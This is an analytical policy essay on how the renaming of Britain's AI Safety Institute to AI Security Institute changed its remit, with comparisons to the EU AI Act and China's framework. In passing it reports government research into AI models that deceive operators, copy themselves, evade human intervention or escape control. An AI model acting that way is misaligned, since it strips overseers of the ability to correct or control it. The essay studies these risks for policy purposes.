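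Applying these results to a power grid takes some guesswork. A radiologist may decide alone, while a grid operator works with colleagues, has alarms and automatic cut-outs, and can often reverse a switching action. But the operator may have only seconds to think. An electricity company could test how its operators are affected by using its existing training simulators and giving some of them an assistant that is occasionally wrong. Thapa and colleagues recommend limiting what an assistant may do and requiring a person to approve important actions. The mammography results suggest that approval alone is a weak safeguard, because the person who approves has usually just read the machine's opinion. Having operators write down their own view before they see the assistant's might help.

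### Which harms needed an adversary

| Subject | Strongest measured effect | Was an adversary needed? | Effect on the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political persuasion | One open conversation moves opinions by about 9 points out of 100 | Only for secret or deceptive persuasion | Not shown |
| Voting information | Chatbots get about 5 to 8% of answers wrong | No | Not shown |
| Companion chatbots | Heavier users are lonelier, though the cause is unclear | No | Not shown |
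| Automated trading | A brief market collapse in 2010 | No, though one may have contributed | Shown for simple programs, not for current AI |
| Operators | Accuracy falls from about 80% to 20% after bad advice | No | Not shown |

Most of these harms can happen without an adversary. Covert persuasion is the exception, but the adversary might be the company that owns the chatbot. In that case, an engineer who protects the model from outsiders would find nothing wrong, because nobody would have broken into it.

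The best evidence that AI has damaged an institution still comes from the Dutch benefits scandal, where officials and harsh rules caused most of the damage, and from the websites that limited access during the PHP emergency. Both cases support a narrower claim than that AI is undermining democracy or the economy.

The empty results in the last column are only weak evidence that no such effects exist. Opinion polls are often wrong by two or three points, so they could not have revealed a one-point shift caused by AI in a 2026 national election. Markets have gone through few crises since language models became common, and friendships take years to change. People would probably have noticed a large effect on any of these systems by now, but they could easily have missed a moderate one.

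## Whether the name changes what governments protect

Moderate harm to elections, markets or friendships is easy to miss unless someone is responsible for looking for it. In Britain, part of that responsibility belongs to the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. If the name of a policy decides what a government protects, we would expect AISI's work to have changed too.

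### The plan of November 2023

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four subjects for the institute's first tests of AI models:

- *Dual-use capabilities*: whether a model could help someone commit cybercrime, obtain a weapon or run a disinformation campaign.
- *Societal impacts*: psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased answers, systemic discrimination, and effects on democracy and trust in institutions.
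- *System safety and security*: whether a model's safeguards hold up against people who try to break them.
- *Loss of control*: whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or get around human attempts to intervene.

This is close to the broad definition of AI security, although the institute was then called the AI Safety Institute. The policy paper also explicitly put security in scope.

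However, it was a plan that described what early tests would "likely" cover, so it can't show how much the institute later tested for bias.

The government had also wavered over bias from the start. *AI Safety Summit introduction*, written before Britain hosted the first such summit in 2023, said that existing international and domestic processes were the best way to deal with misinformation, bias and mass automation. But *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised that the institute would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. The two positions are compatible, since the first was about what diplomats should discuss and the second was about what scientists should test. Still, a Conservative government argued that bias belongs elsewhere before the name changed and before a Labour government made the same argument.

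### The renaming

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would set up a team with the Home Office to work on criminal misuse, and it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same press release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change".

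Both statements can be true only if the institute had never done much about bias. Kyle (2025) more or less claimed this ten days later in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, which said the new name better reflected the priorities that the team had "always focussed on". That may describe what the staff were doing, but it doesn't fit the 2023 plan, which listed both biased answers and systemic discrimination. At the very least, the government dropped bias from the plan.

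Freedom of speech is odder, because it was not one of the four subjects in 2023, so the government was promising to avoid something the institute had not planned to prioritise. One possible reason is diplomatic. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* notes that Britain joined the United States that same week in refusing to sign an international agreement on AI in Paris. The timing is suggestive, but it does not prove why ministers chose those words.

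Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, worried that the change would leave a gap and said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for harms it had earlier promised to tackle. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that ignoring such risks could turn the public against AI. This objection is hard for the government to dismiss, because it had said that the renamed institute would boost public confidence.

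Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, was more concerned about who makes decisions. He argued that if the government stopped examining what data companies use to train their models, the largest internet platforms would settle the matter by themselves. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* raised a third worry, that the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory meant the government was turning towards using advanced AI in defence.

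Kyle responded to the first objection by saying that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI, and the department's work on AI *assurance*, meaning checks that an AI system is fit to use. He also gave a reason for the institute's priorities that was unrelated to its name, saying that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months.

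AI's rising capabilities are a good reason to do more work on weapons and hacking. Giving the work on bias to other organizations can also be sensible, because scientists who test the most advanced models may know little about a benefits office and the one narrow model it uses. But how well this arrangement works depends on how well those organizations handle bias.

Andy Burnham broke up Kyle's department after becoming prime minister in 2026. AISI moves to the Cabinet Office, alongside a new AI taskforce, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. Online safety and misinformation go to the culture department, according to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*. So the team that studies how AI might manipulate people and the officials who deal with misinformation now answer to different ministers.

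The best evidence on whether other bodies address bias comes from a parliamentary inquiry. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, found the law "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some of the harm, but no single body coordinates them, and some victims will get no redress. The committee heard about AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and AI that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause. It wants an AI Bill and a new regulator.

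Birtwistle's worry therefore looks well founded, but the renaming is not to blame for all of this. The committee's complaint is about laws and regulators, and AISI was never a regulator under either name.

### What AISI works on now

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six risk domains:

1. Cyber misuse is the use of AI to carry out or support cyberattacks.
2. Dual-use science is the misuse of AI that is good at scientific work.
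3. Criminal misuse covers other crimes, such as embezzlement.
4. Autonomous systems are a risk if they escape control or do harm without meaningful oversight.
5. Societal resilience concerns what happens as AI spreads through the economy and society.
6. Human influence is the use of AI to manipulate, persuade or deceive people.

The institute chooses risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security. Bias is not one of the six it chose, but most of the rest of the 2023 plan remains, and some of the work on society is new.

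| Subject | Plan of November 2023 | Research agenda after the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and dangerous science | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| Strength of safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Yes | Yes, with its own domain |
| Crime | Mainly cybercrime | Yes, with its own domain |
| Overreliance, unstable markets and lost jobs | Not among the four subjects | Yes, under societal resilience |
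| Privacy | Yes | Not a domain, though some grants cover it |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Not a domain |

The agenda describes societal resilience as a new activity for 2025, which is surprising because AISI dropped the word "Safety" from its name that same year. The agenda gives priority to sectors that matter most to people's lives, especially where people encounter AI in ways they can't control or consent to. The hypothetical benefits office fits that description well, because its applicants can't take their claims to another office.

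In *Navigating the uncharted*, the institute gives the team's four priorities:

- *Critical overreliance*: operators of energy grids, supply chains or telephone networks may depend so much on AI that its mistakes cause accidents or widespread failures.
- *Emotional dependence*: people, particularly the young, may become unhealthily attached to AI companions.
- *Fraud and crime*: criminals use AI to make scams more convincing and to run more of them.
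- *Financial instability*: AI agents that react to one another may make markets more volatile, or even cause a crash.

The team also wants to monitor effects on jobs, information, education, health care and justice.

Of the four priorities, only fraud and crime necessarily involves an adversary. An engineer who took the word "Security" literally would not expect the other three. The institute also kept working on political persuasion, and its large experiment with chatbots came out ten months after the renaming.

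Its grants have a similar range. *Strengthening AI Resilience* announces grants of up to £200,000 each for 20 projects, which the institute chose from more than 300 applications. A project at the Alan Turing Institute studies how AI-made disinformation could stir up disorder after a security incident, and one at Ulster University looks at AI agents in judges' decisions. Researchers in Southampton, London and Queensland are trying to stop AI from using a photograph to work out where someone is. Other projects concern training for union members, who may notice a failing system before their managers do, and the risks of AI in local government decisions.

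These grants are good evidence that the institute did not stop working to protect society. They are weaker evidence about its priorities under the new name, because they are small and the government first announced the programme at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, before the name changed.

Public documents give an incomplete picture of the institute's work. The list of domains doesn't show how many people work on each one. The institute also says it can't publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive. Some work on unequal treatment may continue under other headings. For example, one study of deception is designed to find out whether AI deceives some groups more easily than others, which is close to a question about fairness.

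### The autumn of 2026

The government's language has since broadened again, but most of its measures still address attacks and loss of control. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called for a whole-society approach to resilience. With his speech, the Cabinet Office announced measures that include wider use of AI to find flaws in government software, after pilots found and dealt with more than 1,000. Officials would also plan for major incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually prepare for, and consider how organisations should report near misses.

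On 29 November, AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read passages from the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) transcribes them. In these passages, the directors describe companies using AI to build their next models, with evidence that this speeds up development. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI could outrun people's ability to oversee and control it. They were not writing mainly about spies or criminals. The institute also said there was no reliable proof that current safety methods would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times (2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

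The institute's most prominent warning since it took the name "Security" is about what most researchers would call safety. The Center for AI Policy feared in 2025 that the new name would lead AISI to neglect AI that fails by accident, but AISI has not neglected such failures in the most advanced systems. Kyle had told Parliament in February 2025 that risks might come from the models themselves.

Burnham responded with four principles, which he wants the G20 countries to agree on in 2027. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve good ends and stay out of the hands of bad actors. None of the four mentions fairness, though it could come under the last.

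The same week, it emerged that attackers had hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most of Britain's benefits. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools, though investigators had not finished. Burnham also told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Part of that large rise could come from victims looking harder for signs of AI.

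The government's main legal response, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. For government services, ministers have promised only a review of whether the rules should apply. A water company would therefore have to report a serious attack, while the department that pays people's rent might not. The bill lists the services it covers, and changing AISI's name would not change that list.

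### Seventeen days without access

AISI can test a new model before release only if the company that made it agrees. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how, in September 2026, the White House reportedly asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had completed their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days.

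This episode is the closest thing to an experiment on the subject, because the institute's name and research agenda stayed the same while its access to the models changed. If a company finishes a model 30 days before release, a 17-day delay uses up more than half the time for outside testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri rely on press reports for the episode, and they don't identify any danger that AISI missed because of it. But it shows that a foreign government could interrupt the institute's main work with a request.

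The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) treats this as one of ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Nobody has a statutory power to demand access to a model or to stop a company from deploying it. Companies don't have to report incidents or let an independent body verify their safety claims. The first gap the committee lists is that the government has never defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. Much as Khlaaf and Myers West do, the committee wants that decision made by ministers who answer to Parliament.

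There are arguments against giving AISI such powers. Companies now share models early and discuss weaknesses frankly, but they might share only the legal minimum with an institute that could punish them. British law also has limited reach. As the committee notes, firms based in the United States and China develop most of the best models. Britain could ban the sale of a model within its borders, but it could not stop people from downloading open weights that a Chinese company had already released.

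The first argument has weakened since September, because the 17 days showed that goodwill can fail even when a company has no complaint about AISI. The second is a good reason to seek an international agreement as well as a law. The government is still undecided. Narayan (2026) told the committee in September that the full range of interventions was under consideration, and in October he promised to legislate "wherever necessary". On 30 November the prime minister was still asking companies to cooperate.

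Even a strong power to access models would not bring bias back into AISI's work. AISI would see more of each model, but its scientists would still test for the six risks on their list.

### The European Union's longer list

The European Union's 2024 AI Act divides the subject differently, covering it under three kinds of rules rather than a single heading for AI security.

Article 15 covers most of what engineers mean by security and robustness. It requires AI systems that the law classes as high-risk to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives, including against poisoned data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Developers of systems that keep learning after release must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect what the system does later. The benefits office had this problem when it retrained its model on its own hasty rejections.

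Article 3(65) defines *systemic risk*, a term that applies only to the most capable general-purpose models. Such risks can spread at scale and have a significant impact on the European market, either through a model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". That last phrase covers nearly as much as the broad definition of AI security.

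The third group of rules protects fundamental rights directly. The high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits, and a public body must assess the effect on people's rights before it uses such a system. The Act's credit-scoring entry exempts AI that detects financial fraud, so the high-risk rules would apply to the benefits office's model but probably not to the hypothetical bank's.

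The EU's AI Act covers discrimination but excludes AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. Britain's institute concentrates on national security and leaves discrimination to others.

But many of these duties do not apply yet. The Act's first bans, on practices such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025. Duties for new general-purpose models followed in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. The high-risk rules, including Article 15, were due in August 2026, but in May of that year negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery. On that timetable, someone whose benefits are delayed today by a biased model must wait another year for most of the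 Act's protection. Older laws on discrimination and data protection still apply, as they did in the Dutch scandal.

In practice, the focus is also narrower than the definition of systemic risk. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers of the most capable models should always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They are also supposed to consider threats to fundamental rights, but these are not among the four. Although the code stems from a law about rights, its list for the most advanced models is rather similar to that of a security institute. One likely reason is that laboratories can test for these four risks, whereas discrimination depends heavily on where a model is used and on whom.

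### One word in Chinese

A large effect of the name would be easiest to see in China, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. The title of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee updated in September 2025, could just as well be translated with "Security" instead of "Safety".

The framework covers faults in models, poisoned data, cyberattacks, and help making weapons. It also covers discrimination, emotional dependence on human-like AI, upheaval in the job market, and loss of human control. So it includes nearly everything on AISI's list, plus the one large subject that AISI dropped.

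*Anquan* also includes the political order. The first version of the framework, from 2024, warned that AI-generated content could threaten "ideological security". The framework is guidance, and companies have to act on this idea mainly because of China's rules for generative AI. The national standard for generative AI services lists the risks that companies must screen for, including both incitement to subvert state power and discrimination by ethnicity, religion or sex. A chatbot therefore fails on grounds of *anquan* if it insults a minority or criticises one-party rule.

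A Chinese user may get real protection against discrimination. But the same official who checks that a chatbot doesn't discriminate also checks that it won't help her criticise the government, so a longer list of risks doesn't necessarily make her more secure.

The double meaning of *anquan* does not explain this well. German also has one word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security, and Germany applies the EU's Act, which has no rule against criticising the government. It matters more who writes the list and whether anyone can challenge it in a free election or an independent court. At most, having a single word makes it easier to cover faulty models and political opponents in one document without explaining what they have in common.

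### Names, powers and budgets

The name explains the least about what governments protect. Ministers removed bias from AISI's remit on the day they changed its name, but they did so with a sentence in a press release that they could have written under the old name. Loss of control, emotional dependence and unstable markets stayed in the remit. In the United States, Lutnick also gave CAISI a new list of tasks when he renamed it. Because the name and the tasks changed together in both countries, nobody can fully separate their effects. A name may also influence who applies for a job at an institute or which projects its staff feel able to propose, and those effects could take years to appear.

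Legal powers explain more than the name does about what governments protect. They determine which subjects someone must deal with and whether the work can happen at all. European benefits offices will have to consider applicants' rights because a law lists benefits, while British government services may stay outside the new cyber rules because a bill does not list them. For 17 days, AISI could not make sure that its work could happen. Even a strong power leaves out honest newcomers at the benefits office if its list is too short to include benefits, and a longer list leaves them out until its duties start in 2027.

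Budgets might matter as much as powers, but the public figures aren't detailed enough to tell. The British government has announced £500 million on top of an earlier £200 million. That money is for testing advanced AI, for cyber defence, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The total doesn't show how much AISI will get, let alone its societal resilience team.

AISI could settle much of the argument by publishing what it spent on each subject in the year before February 2025 and in each year since. Kyle was wrong if AISI closed a team, but if it spent almost nothing on bias in 2024, he was right that the work did not change, and the critics' real complaint is that the 2023 plan was never carried out. The figures would also show whether the institute does much work on societal resilience or mainly lists it on its website.
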